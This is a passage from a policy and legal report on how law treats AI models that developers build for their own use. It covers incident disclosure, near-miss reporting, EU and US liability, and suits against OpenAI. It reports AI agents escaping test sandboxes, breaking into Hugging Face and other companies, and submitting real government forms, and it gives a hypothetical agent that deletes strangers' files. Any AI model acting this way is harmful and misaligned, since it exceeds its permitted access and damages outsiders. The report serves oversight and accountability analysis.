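| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August 2026 | Anthropic reported it to the government and disclosed it in October |
| Three companies hacked by Gemini (Google) | 2026 | Google confirmed it nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked |

The public did not first learn of any of these incidents from a mandatory report. The Hugging Face incident became public fastest because the victim was a technology company with its own security staff, who found the intrusion, published an account and, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), went to law enforcement. Victims are much less help in exposing incidents when they aren't monitoring their own systems. Nobody was looking after the wiki, and the Australian government did not know about the Medicare breach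 until OpenAI wrote to it.

Anthropic's visa case is the best example of voluntary disclosure. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. The department might never have traced them to an AI company, so Anthropic gave up a real chance of keeping the incident quiet by disclosing it. A company can also choose not to disclose an incident, and outsiders can't count how often that happens.

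In the Gemini case, an outside laboratory was running the test, but the public still heard nothing for nearly two months. A second organisation helps only if it has a duty or a reason to disclose incidents, and a testing firm that depends on developers for work may have neither.

### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and a monitor stops it before it reaches the internet, there is no victim to complain and researchers will find no trace on anyone else's systems. Outsiders will learn of it only if the company discloses it or an employee speaks up. Current rules barely require companies to disclose near misses. The Code mentions them as background that a company might include in a report on a serious incident, and the only Californian incident category that does not require harm is the one on deception.

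OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when responders found agents reaching systems outside their task, is an example of what this leaves out. If OpenAI had been required to file a near-miss report within five days, the report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. A regulator would probably not have acted in nine days, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and get approval to send it. The incident responders might then have learned what one team had known since May.

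GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. Preserved logs would help settle disputes like the one over RubyGems.

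A law requiring companies to report every near miss would overwhelm the AI Office. At the rate Anthropic reported for August 2026, its screening blocked over 21,000 agent actions in a month, most of them probably trivial. A company could also hide an alarming case among thousands of trivial ones. If the law instead required reports only on "significant" near misses, the company would again decide which ones those were.

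Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring full reports only for the most serious incidents, and a short notice or an entry in a periodic summary for a broad range of others. The duty to report would depend on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. These criteria are easier to apply early than "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that escaped its sandbox would meet the security criterion whatever it did next, and a regulator could check network logs to see whether the rule applied without determining what the agent intended.

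Wider reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that finds more near misses has more to report, while one with poor monitoring can truthfully report few or none. GovAI therefore proposes testing safe harbours, which would give a developer some protection from penalties if it reports early and candidly. For the same reason, Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company could not avoid reporting by assessing less. When the developer is also the deployer and the only user, a safe harbour may shield the one organisation that could be held responsible. That is easier to accept for near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss, than for a break-in at another company.

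## Who can sue, and on what ground

A safe harbour from regulatory penalties does not necessarily protect a company from lawsuits by people its model has harmed, who can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. A court can order the company to pay compensation and hand over its records. But claimants need a legal ground, and many of the strongest grounds developed around products that one party sells to another, whereas an internal model has no buyer.

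### How a chain of companies shares the cost

Suppose a web-design firm licenses a coding agent from a vendor and uses it to update an online shop. The agent deletes the shop's order database, which costs the shop €1 million. The shop can usually sue the design firm for breach of contract without proving that anyone was careless. The design firm pays and then tries to recover the money from the vendor.

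The design firm's contract with the vendor may include a *warranty*, a promise about how the agent will perform, or an *indemnity*, a promise to cover claims that other people bring. Vendors usually limit both. If the loss is €1 million and the contract caps the vendor's liability at €200,000, the design firm bears the other €800,000. If there is no cap and both companies are legally responsible for the loss, the design firm can ask a court to divide the cost according to blame, which is called *contribution*. A vendor that was 70% at fault would owe €700,000.

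If the vendor runs the agent for its own purposes, and the agent gets onto the internet and deletes the same database, the vendor is the only defendant. It has no customer to blame for bad instructions, and the shop does not have to work out whether the fault lay in the agent's design or in how staff used it. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that an agent with no owner is the harder problem.

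The shop is still worse off in one respect, because it has no contract with the vendor. It must rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between people who have made no agreement, and will usually have to prove carelessness. The dispute also no longer involves the design firm, which would have had a contract to enforce, a large loss to recover and months of experience with the agent.

An organisation that develops, deploys and uses its own AI can sometimes shift part of the blame to a supplier or the victim. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in JFrog's software. They also used leaked Hugging Face login details, according to the complaint that Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes. OpenAI could try to recover money from JFrog, if the software licence allows it, or argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault. Hugging Face might also have a contract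 claim against OpenAI, because OpenAI was its customer and online services commonly prohibit unauthorised access in their terms. Most victims of an escaped agent would have no contract with its developer.

### What the EU's directive covers

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and takes effect through national laws. According to the European Parliament's summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

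Article 4 defines software as a product, and recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". A company that writes an agent for its own engineers is therefore a manufacturer even if it never sells the agent.

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Whether this defence covers an internal system depends on what "putting into service" means. Article 4(9) defines it as a product's first use in the Union, as part of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed the product on the market. Recital 26 gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples.

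This definition covers internal systems more clearly than the AI Act's. It requires a first use, while the AI Act requires someone to supply the system for its intended purpose. Scannell's objection that no company intends its model to escape is therefore weaker under the directive. The directive also has no general exemption for research and testing. A company could still argue that a test is not yet a use, or that an experiment is not a commercial activity, and the text does not settle either point.

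The Court of Justice's 2001 decision in *Veedfald*, under the 1985 directive, favours the claimant. A Danish public hospital flushed a donor kidney with a fluid that the hospital's owner had made in-house, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The Court rejected the owner's defence that it had never put the fluid into circulation. The new directive protects any natural person, whatever their relationship to the manufacturer, so it should not matter much that the patient in *Veedfald* had come to the hospital for treatment, while an escaped agent's victims may never have heard of the company.

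Geography is a bigger obstacle, because a company that has used a model only in California can say that it never put the model into service in the Union. A European victim could reply that the model was first used in the Union when the agent ran commands on the victim's computer. That stretches the word "use", which normally implies that someone chose to use the product. Such a model is therefore the hardest to bring under this directive, as it is under the AI Act.

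Continuous change makes safety checks difficult to time, but it can help a claimant. Under recital 40, a substantially modified product counts as put into service again on the day of the change. An agent that staff first used in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably appeared after the product went into service, but not if the defect lies in software it still controls. A company that keeps its model in-house nearly always controls the software.

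### Whose losses count

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. If an agent destroys a laptop that a freelance photographer uses for both work and personal purposes, the photographer can claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it.

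Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive. An older applicant rejected by the in-house hiring tool must rely on equality law. The directive would also do little for the victims of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, even if they were private individuals, because it covers destroyed data but not leaked data. Someone whose personal data leaked would have to rely on data protection law.

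Claims against companies that build AI for their own use are therefore strongest for physical harm and lost personal files. Much of the harm from internal AI in 2026 was of other kinds, and many of the victims were organisations.

### Getting evidence from the only company that has it

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant who had to rely on public information would find it very hard to prove a defect in an unreleased model.

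Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can take measures to protect trade secrets. When one company builds and runs the agent, a single order can cover the training records, the instructions and the logs. If separate companies do these things, the claimant might have to seek the evidence from a vendor in one country and an operator in another.

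If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would otherwise face excessive difficulties need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

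Gaps in the AI Act can make compensation harder to obtain, because the presumption of defect based on safety rules requires a breach of those rules. If the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks does not apply to an unreleased model, a claimant cannot point to a breach of that duty. Similarly, a company that kept no logs faces this presumption only if the law required its product to be capable of logging. The other presumptions remain available.

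A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. A company whose staff had already seen its agents escape would struggle to use this defence. Arguing that the model surprised everyone would not help either, because under recital 32 a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

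Businesses have to use national law, which usually means proving fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let claimants, including companies, seek disclosure about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. There is therefore no EU-wide rule to help a company whose servers have been damaged by an internal model.

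### American law without a sale

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies strict product liability to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. A company that has never let the product leave its own hands has normally made no sale or distribution on which to base a claim. When a product has been distributed, which can include giving out free samples, a bystander can often sue as well as the buyer, and a business can sue over damage to its property. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all.

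If an unreleased model destroys a company's servers, the company therefore has no strict product liability claim under the EU directive, which can cover the model but doesn't protect companies. It normally has no such claim under American law either, because strict product liability there can protect companies but normally doesn't cover an unreleased model.

The main alternative in the United States is *negligence*. The victim must show that the AI company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates. When one company is developer, deployer and user, its records may help to prove carelessness. OpenAI switched off safeguards for its own test that it gave its customers, which is evidence of what it could have done, although some of them would have spoiled the test. The monitoring it introduced after the break-in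 is less useful to a claimant, because California evidence law generally bars the use of later precautions to prove negligence.

A company is also liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. The victim must show that someone's conduct fell short, but need not prove which engineer was most to blame. This reduces the problem of many hands. If one team ignores a warning and another restarts a dangerous test, the victim can sue the same company over both mistakes.

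An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful act, but this liability does not extend so easily to the acts of an AI agent. In law an agent is a person who acts for another, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as tools. Even so, since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else's carelessness.

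Strict liability might still apply on another ground. American courts impose it for *abnormally dangerous* activities, such as blasting with explosives, that carry a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI fits this category because it poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

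This approach suits internal models because it depends on the activity and requires no sale. But the Hugging Face break-in is a weak case for it. OpenAI had monitors that it did not use, and it restarted the tests before it understood what had gone wrong. This suggests that ordinary care might have prevented the attack, so the case looks like negligence. The approach would fit better if agents escaped from a company that had taken every known precaution.

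Congress could also change the basis of liability by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defects such as unsafe design or inadequate warnings. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027. A right to sue over missing warnings would do little for a stranger harmed by a developer's internal agent, because the stranger would not have read them. A claim for unsafe design would be more useful if courts applied it to systems that a developer uses only internally.

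### One agent, three victims

Suppose the imaginary AI company's engineers in Dublin start using a new coding agent in January 2027. An engineer tells it to free up storage space. The agent gets past its network restrictions and deletes files on every machine it can reach. A retired teacher in Cork loses 20 years of family photographs. A logistics firm in Galway loses the data on its servers and cannot trade for two days. One of the company's own designers loses three months of work.

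The teacher can sue under the directive. She must prove that she lost her files, that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. An agent that deletes strangers' files plainly lacks the safety people expect. The court can order the company to disclose its logs. The company cannot defend itself by claiming that it never put the agent into service, because its engineers were using it in Dublin.

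Her claim may be too small to pursue alone. If she has a free backup, she may have suffered no material loss. If she paid €600 to a data-recovery service, she can claim that amount, but compensation for the sentimental value of the photographs depends on national law. Few people would sue over €600, but if 5,000 people each lost that amount, a representative action could seek €3 million for all of them. She must also find out whose agent it was, but the three-year limit for starting a claim does not begin until she knows, or should know, who the manufacturer is.

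The logistics firm cannot use the directive because it is not a natural person. It has to show under Irish negligence law that the AI company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, for example by giving an agent with deletion rights a route to the internet. The firm should be able to recover the cost of restoring its data more easily than two days of lost business, since courts are often reluctant to award purely financial losses. Its lawyers can ask for internal documents, but they cannot rely on the directive's presumptions.

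The designer probably has no claim for the lost work, because it belongs to her employer and she has still received her salary. If she loses a bonus because the project is late, her employment contract may give her a claim. If the agent also deleted personal photographs from her own phone, she is in the same position as the teacher, because the directive does not exclude employees.

The AI company bears the loss of those three months and has nobody to sue. If it had licensed the agent from a vendor, it could have claimed under the contract, and the vendor would have learned that its agent deletes files. Because the company developed the agent itself, it can record the loss as a project delay.

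If the agent had been built, used and let loose in California, the teacher could no longer rely on strict liability and, like the logistics firm, would have to prove negligence. Both could also consider California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, which lets the owner of a computer sue for losses from unauthorised access. But they would have to prove that the AI company acted knowingly.

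| Victim | Claim in Ireland | Claim in California | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher | Strict liability under the directive | Negligence; possibly section 502 | Tracing the agent, and a loss too small to justify a lawsuit |
| Logistics firm | Negligence | Negligence; possibly section 502 or abnormally dangerous activity | Proving carelessness and recovering lost business |
| Designer, for the lost work | None, except perhaps a contract claim for a lost bonus | None, except perhaps a contract claim for a lost bonus | The work belongs to the employer |
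| Designer, for personal files | Strict liability under the directive | Negligence; possibly section 502 | The same problems as the teacher, except that she knows whose agent it was |

### The nonprofit's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in has led to at least two lawsuits, neither filed by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint relies directly on OpenAI's combined roles, arguing that the company "is both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm".

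LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking section 502. It does not own the computers that the agents entered, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property because of them. LASST says it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided the organisation had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself. Whether three briefings are enough is open to dispute.

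Proving knowledge may be harder. Section 502 prohibits *knowingly* accessing a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff identified the attack only after it had ended. LASST argues that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The alert of 27 June partly supports this, because responders then saw agents reaching systems outside their task. But it did not show them that agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later.

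The agents' reasoning is better evidence of knowledge, since some of them wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised. A court would have to decide whether a company knows what its software has written in a log that no employee has read. Section 1714.46 does not settle this, because it removes a defence and the claimant still has to prove knowledge.

LASST wants an injunction, not damages. One order it seeks would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. Such access is already illegal, but breaking the order could also put OpenAI in contempt of court. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

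### California's suit

Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

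These claims avoid several obstacles that private victims face, because the state does not need a contract, a sale or a financial loss of its own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests. The case on misleading statements therefore depends partly on what OpenAI said publicly, and a company that said nothing about its internal tests would be harder to sue on that ground.

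The nuisance claim does not have this weakness, but the state must show that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares. One break-in at one company might not be enough, so the state points to a pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and it has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

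The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each of a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion.

The state has already had difficulty obtaining evidence. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the complaint says the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but OpenAI's technical report says it learned from an alert in its own systems. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, could settle that disagreement. OpenAI says the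 suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces. Neither this case nor LASST's had produced a reported ruling by early December.

Neither suit includes a strict product liability claim. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida made such a claim in June in its case over ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers to the public. In September, Florida's attorney general also asked the court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A case about a product already on the market could therefore lead to an order covering unreleased models.

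### Why the direct victim has not sued

Hugging Face has the clearest claim over the break-in, because it owns the affected systems and bore the cost of responding. *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action at that time. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributes Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons". The company hosts models for the whole industry and counts OpenAI among its customers, so it may value cooperation more than a judgment.

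According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Delangue instead asked OpenAI to release the records of what its agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. OpenAI can refuse both requests. If Hugging Face sued, it could use discovery to demand the records, but a court might keep them confidential and outside researchers might never see them.

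## How other regulated fields treat things built for the builder's own use

Lawsuits come after the harm, and even a victim with a strong claim may choose not to sue. Regulators in older fields have tried to act earlier. Hospitals, laboratories, factories and banks have built things for their own use for decades, and the rules on what they must do before using what they build vary widely.

### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

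Suppose a children's hospital writes a program that outlines tumours on scans, because manufacturers tested the commercial programs only on adults. A company selling such a program in the EU would normally need a notified body to assess it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Devices Regulation, exempts the hospital from this step. Article 5(4) counts a device that a hospital makes and uses as put into service, so the law applies to it. Article 5(5) then lifts most of the law's requirements if the hospital meets certain conditions.

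The hospital must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements and work under an appropriate quality management system. It must document why no equivalent device on the market would serve its patients well enough. It may not transfer the program to another legal entity or manufacture it on an industrial scale. It must keep a file detailed enough for the national authority to check the program's safety, and it must review experience from clinical use and correct any faults. It must also publish a declaration that identifies the program and justifies any failure to fully meet an applicable safety requirement.

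Notified bodies take no part in the assessment, as their association, Team-NB, confirms. National authorities can request information, inspect the hospital and restrict particular types of device. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) lists what they might ask for, including complaints, incidents and performance in routine use. National law determines whether hospitals must report incidents without being asked, so the exemption itself produces no Europe-wide count of failures.

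The condition about equivalent devices requires the hospital to keep comparing its program with commercial products, which partly makes up for the lack of an outside customer. If one of those products is at least as good and meets the patients' needs, the Coordination Group expects the hospital to start switching to it.

Hospitals complain that the paperwork keeps them from using the exemption. HOPE (2026), the European hospital federation, wants lawmakers to reduce the formal requirements considerably and delete point (e), the public declaration in the current text. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would drop the requirement that no equivalent device exists and let hospitals supply one another, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee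 approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee made some changes but largely kept the proposal. The full Parliament was expected to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The draft would restore some of the feedback between maker and user when a second institution is involved. For diagnostic tests, according to LabMed, a professional body for laboratory medicine, an institution that receives an in-house device would have to report incidents to the institution that made it. Both would also have to keep the device traceable.

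The AI Act treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if the product's own rules require an outside assessment. The current exemption therefore probably also frees the hospital's program from the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices.

### Tests that laboratories run themselves

In the United States, a laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory creates and uses, according to MedTech Dive. The laboratory keeps the test and sells only the results, and doctors across the country may treat patients based on those results.

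The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long maintained that these tests were medical devices but generally did not enforce its device rules against them, a policy called *enforcement discretion*. Laboratories instead had to follow a 1988 law on laboratory quality, under which inspectors visit about every two years to examine staff, equipment and quality control. A laboratory must establish that its test measures accurately before it reports results. The inspectors do not judge whether doctors can learn anything useful about a patient's disease from an accurate measurement. New York State is stricter and reviews many such tests before laboratories can use them on samples from its residents.

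Theranos showed how long a company could keep selling a bad test under this system. It ran blood tests in its own laboratories and sold them through pharmacies from 2013. A former employee complained to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015, and a newspaper investigation followed in October. Inspectors then found deficiencies at its California laboratory that put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company later voided two years of results from its own Edison machines. Inspections were already routine, but an employee and a journalist had to draw attention to the problem.

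Regulating in-house tools too strictly can also cause harm. In early 2020, an emergency declaration required laboratories to get FDA authorisation for their own coronavirus tests. The government's test was faulty, and hospital laboratories that could have offered an alternative had to wait until the FDA relaxed its policy at the end of February.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out, over four years, its restraint in regulating laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). The rule added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products (quoted in Gonzalez, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, 2025). *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (AABB, 2025) reports that health care organisations feared the rule would burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care. AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion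 medicine, had itself opposed the rule.

On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because it exceeded the FDA's authority. The court reasoned that a laboratory performing a test provides a professional service, while the device law covers physical products. The FDA did not appeal, and removed the ten words in September. CLP, a trade magazine for laboratories, describes the result as a return to enforcement discretion. That term now fits poorly, because an agency can only decline to use a power it has, and the court found that the FDA lacked this one.

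A company could use the judgment to raise the same objection if an American agency regulated its internal AI model under product law, since the company uses the model for its own work and sells at most the results. The objection is weaker against California's SB 53 because that law does not depend on a product or a sale.

### Machines built for the factory that uses them

European machinery law has no general exemption for machines built for the builder's own use. Under the 2006 Machinery Directive, anyone who builds such a machine is a manufacturer. If a biscuit factory's engineers build a packing machine for their own production line, the factory must assess the risks, fit guards, write instructions, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, just as a vendor would. The regulation due to replace the directive in January 2027 keeps this rule.

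Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, whether or not they sell them. The new regulation requires a notified body to assess a short list of products, including machines in which self-evolving, machine-learning software performs a safety function. If the packing machine used such software to stop its arm when a worker came near, the factory would need an outside assessment before starting it up.

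Both laws exclude machines specially designed for research and intended only for temporary use in a laboratory. According to the Commission's guide to the directive, this exclusion does not cover machines permanently installed in a laboratory for general research. The AI Act's exemption for scientific research has no comparable time limit.

It is hard to tell how well the rule works for own-use machines, because Eurostat's accident statistics sort injuries by industry and by the object involved, and do not record who built the machine. Enforcement has a practical advantage because a missing guard is visible, the workers beside the machine have reason to complain about it, and a labour inspector can walk in and look.

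### Validation inside banks

Banks build models to price loans, detect money laundering and estimate trading losses. Most of these models need no regulator's approval before use, although those that set a bank's minimum capital do. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It dealt with the self-review threat by giving the review to a second group inside the bank. Under the guidance, these validators generally should not have built the model or use it, and they should have no stake in whether it passes.

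SR 11-7 called the underlying principle *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Validators needed technical skill, incentives to find faults, and enough standing for colleagues to act on their findings. Their incentives depended on whom they reported to and how the bank paid them.

The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for validators to have expertise, sufficient independence and the influence to bring about change. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

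The new text is weaker in other respects. It ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to where the validators sit in the organisation, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that it puts less emphasis on their independence. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it were law, and many considered it too prescriptive.

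The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing rapidly. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff must work out suitable controls from its general risk policies. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that its Chief Investment Office traded in London. The office had a limit on its *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95 days out of 100. In January the office was over the limit. It had been developing a new model for the estimate, and the bank's independent Model Review Group approved the model at the end of the month. The new model cut the estimate by about half, which gave the traders room to take more risk.

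The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. It also contained an arithmetical mistake that made prices look half as volatile as they were. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the result should have been 20% (20 divided by 100), but the spreadsheet gave 10% (20 divided by 200).

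The bank dropped the model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It discovered the spreadsheet mistake only afterwards.

SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the model. They were separate from the traders and had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, but they accepted a promise to automate it, which the office did not keep. The bank's own task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the office was over its limit. The 2026 exception for urgent business needs could invite similar pressure, since a trading desk in breach of a limit is likely to consider its need urgent.

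OCC examiners working inside the bank did not prevent the losses either. A Senate investigation found that the OCC had received reports of repeated limit breaches and had not followed them up. People now compare some outside evaluators at AI companies to these on-site examiners.

| Field | What the builder escapes | What the rules require | Who checks | Weakness in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
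| In-house medical devices (EU) | Notified body, CE mark and most other duties | Safety requirements, quality system, documented need, public declaration | The hospital; national authorities on request or by inspection | Hospitals find the paperwork heavy, and incident reporting varies by country |
| Laboratory-developed tests (US) | FDA review | Accurate measurement and a well-run laboratory | Laboratory inspectors; New York State for many tests | No general federal check that a test is medically useful |
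| Own-use machinery (EU) | Almost nothing | The same safety duties as for machines sold | The factory; labour inspectors; a notified body for a few types | Mostly self-assessment |
| Bank models (US) | Approval before use, for most models | Validation and effective challenge, now as non-binding guidance | A separate team in the bank; examiners | Validators can give way under pressure |

### When the harm reaches outsiders

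The hospital exemption rests on the assumption that a device kept within one legal entity can harm only people in that entity's care. Those patients still have doctors who know them, and authorities can inspect the ward. The assumption fails for an AI agent that can reach the internet. For example, OpenAI had not transferred its research model to anyone when agents running on it broke into Hugging Face.

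The Coordination Group interprets the condition as stricter than a ban on sales. A device used outside the institution's legal entity at any time in its life cannot be an in-house device. A similar rule for AI could limit lighter treatment to models that cannot reach outside systems. But OpenAI believed that its test was isolated, so the company would need to prove the isolation beforehand. Ending the exemption only when a model escaped would be too late to protect the victim.

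Bank validation has a different weakness when applied to AI. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and when a trading model fails, the bank usually takes much of the loss. JPMorgan's shareholders bore most of the $6.2 billion loss. A bank therefore has a strong interest in listening to its validators, even if it sometimes fails to. An AI company whose agent damages a stranger's systems may bear little of the loss. Its validators would have to look for harm to outsiders as well as to the company, and the law would probably have to require this, because the company's own losses would not give it enough reason to do so.

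The machinery rule is the easiest to transfer. If a law treated own use like sale, a company could no longer avoid it by arguing that it had never placed an internal model on the market. But the company would have less guidance on how to comply than the biscuit factory, whose engineers can look up how far a guard must stand from a blade. There is no equally settled standard for how much monitoring makes an agent safe.

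### When the uses keep changing

A hospital device, a laboratory test and a packing machine each have a purpose that somebody can write down. The hospital's declaration that its program "outlines tumours on children's scans" is useful because readers can tell from it what the program does and what would count as a new use. But an AI company's declaration for its main internal model would have to cover coding, research, legal work and any other use staff find for it.

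The hospital rules also exclude manufacture on an industrial scale, but a similar limit might be hard to apply to AI. The Coordination Group acknowledges that the law does not define "industrial scale" and suggests weighing volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process case by case. It adds that analysing a large number of samples does not by itself make a test industrial. On that approach, 30,000 copies of one agent might still count as a single in-house device. SB 53 has the same difficulty because it does not define "extensive" internal use.

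Banks have the most useful rules for handling change. They commonly keep an inventory of models in use and under development, and the Federal Reserve describes further analysis as sound practice when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. Banks also continue to monitor models after approval, including by comparing predictions with outcomes. If a credit model predicts 30 defaults among 1,000 borrowers and 50 occur, the bank learns within a year or two that the model is wrong.

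Comparison with outcomes works less well for rare and severe failures. If validators run an agent through 3,000 independent tests and see no dangerous action, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. In general, the limit is about three divided by the number of tests. Anthropic's agents took more than a billion actions in August 2026, and at a rate just below one in 1,000, about a million of those would have been dangerous. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, validators would need three million clean tests that resembled real use, and more when the use changed. A company can gather evidence faster by monitoring real work, but only after its staff have begun to rely on the model.

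### When few people can do the checking

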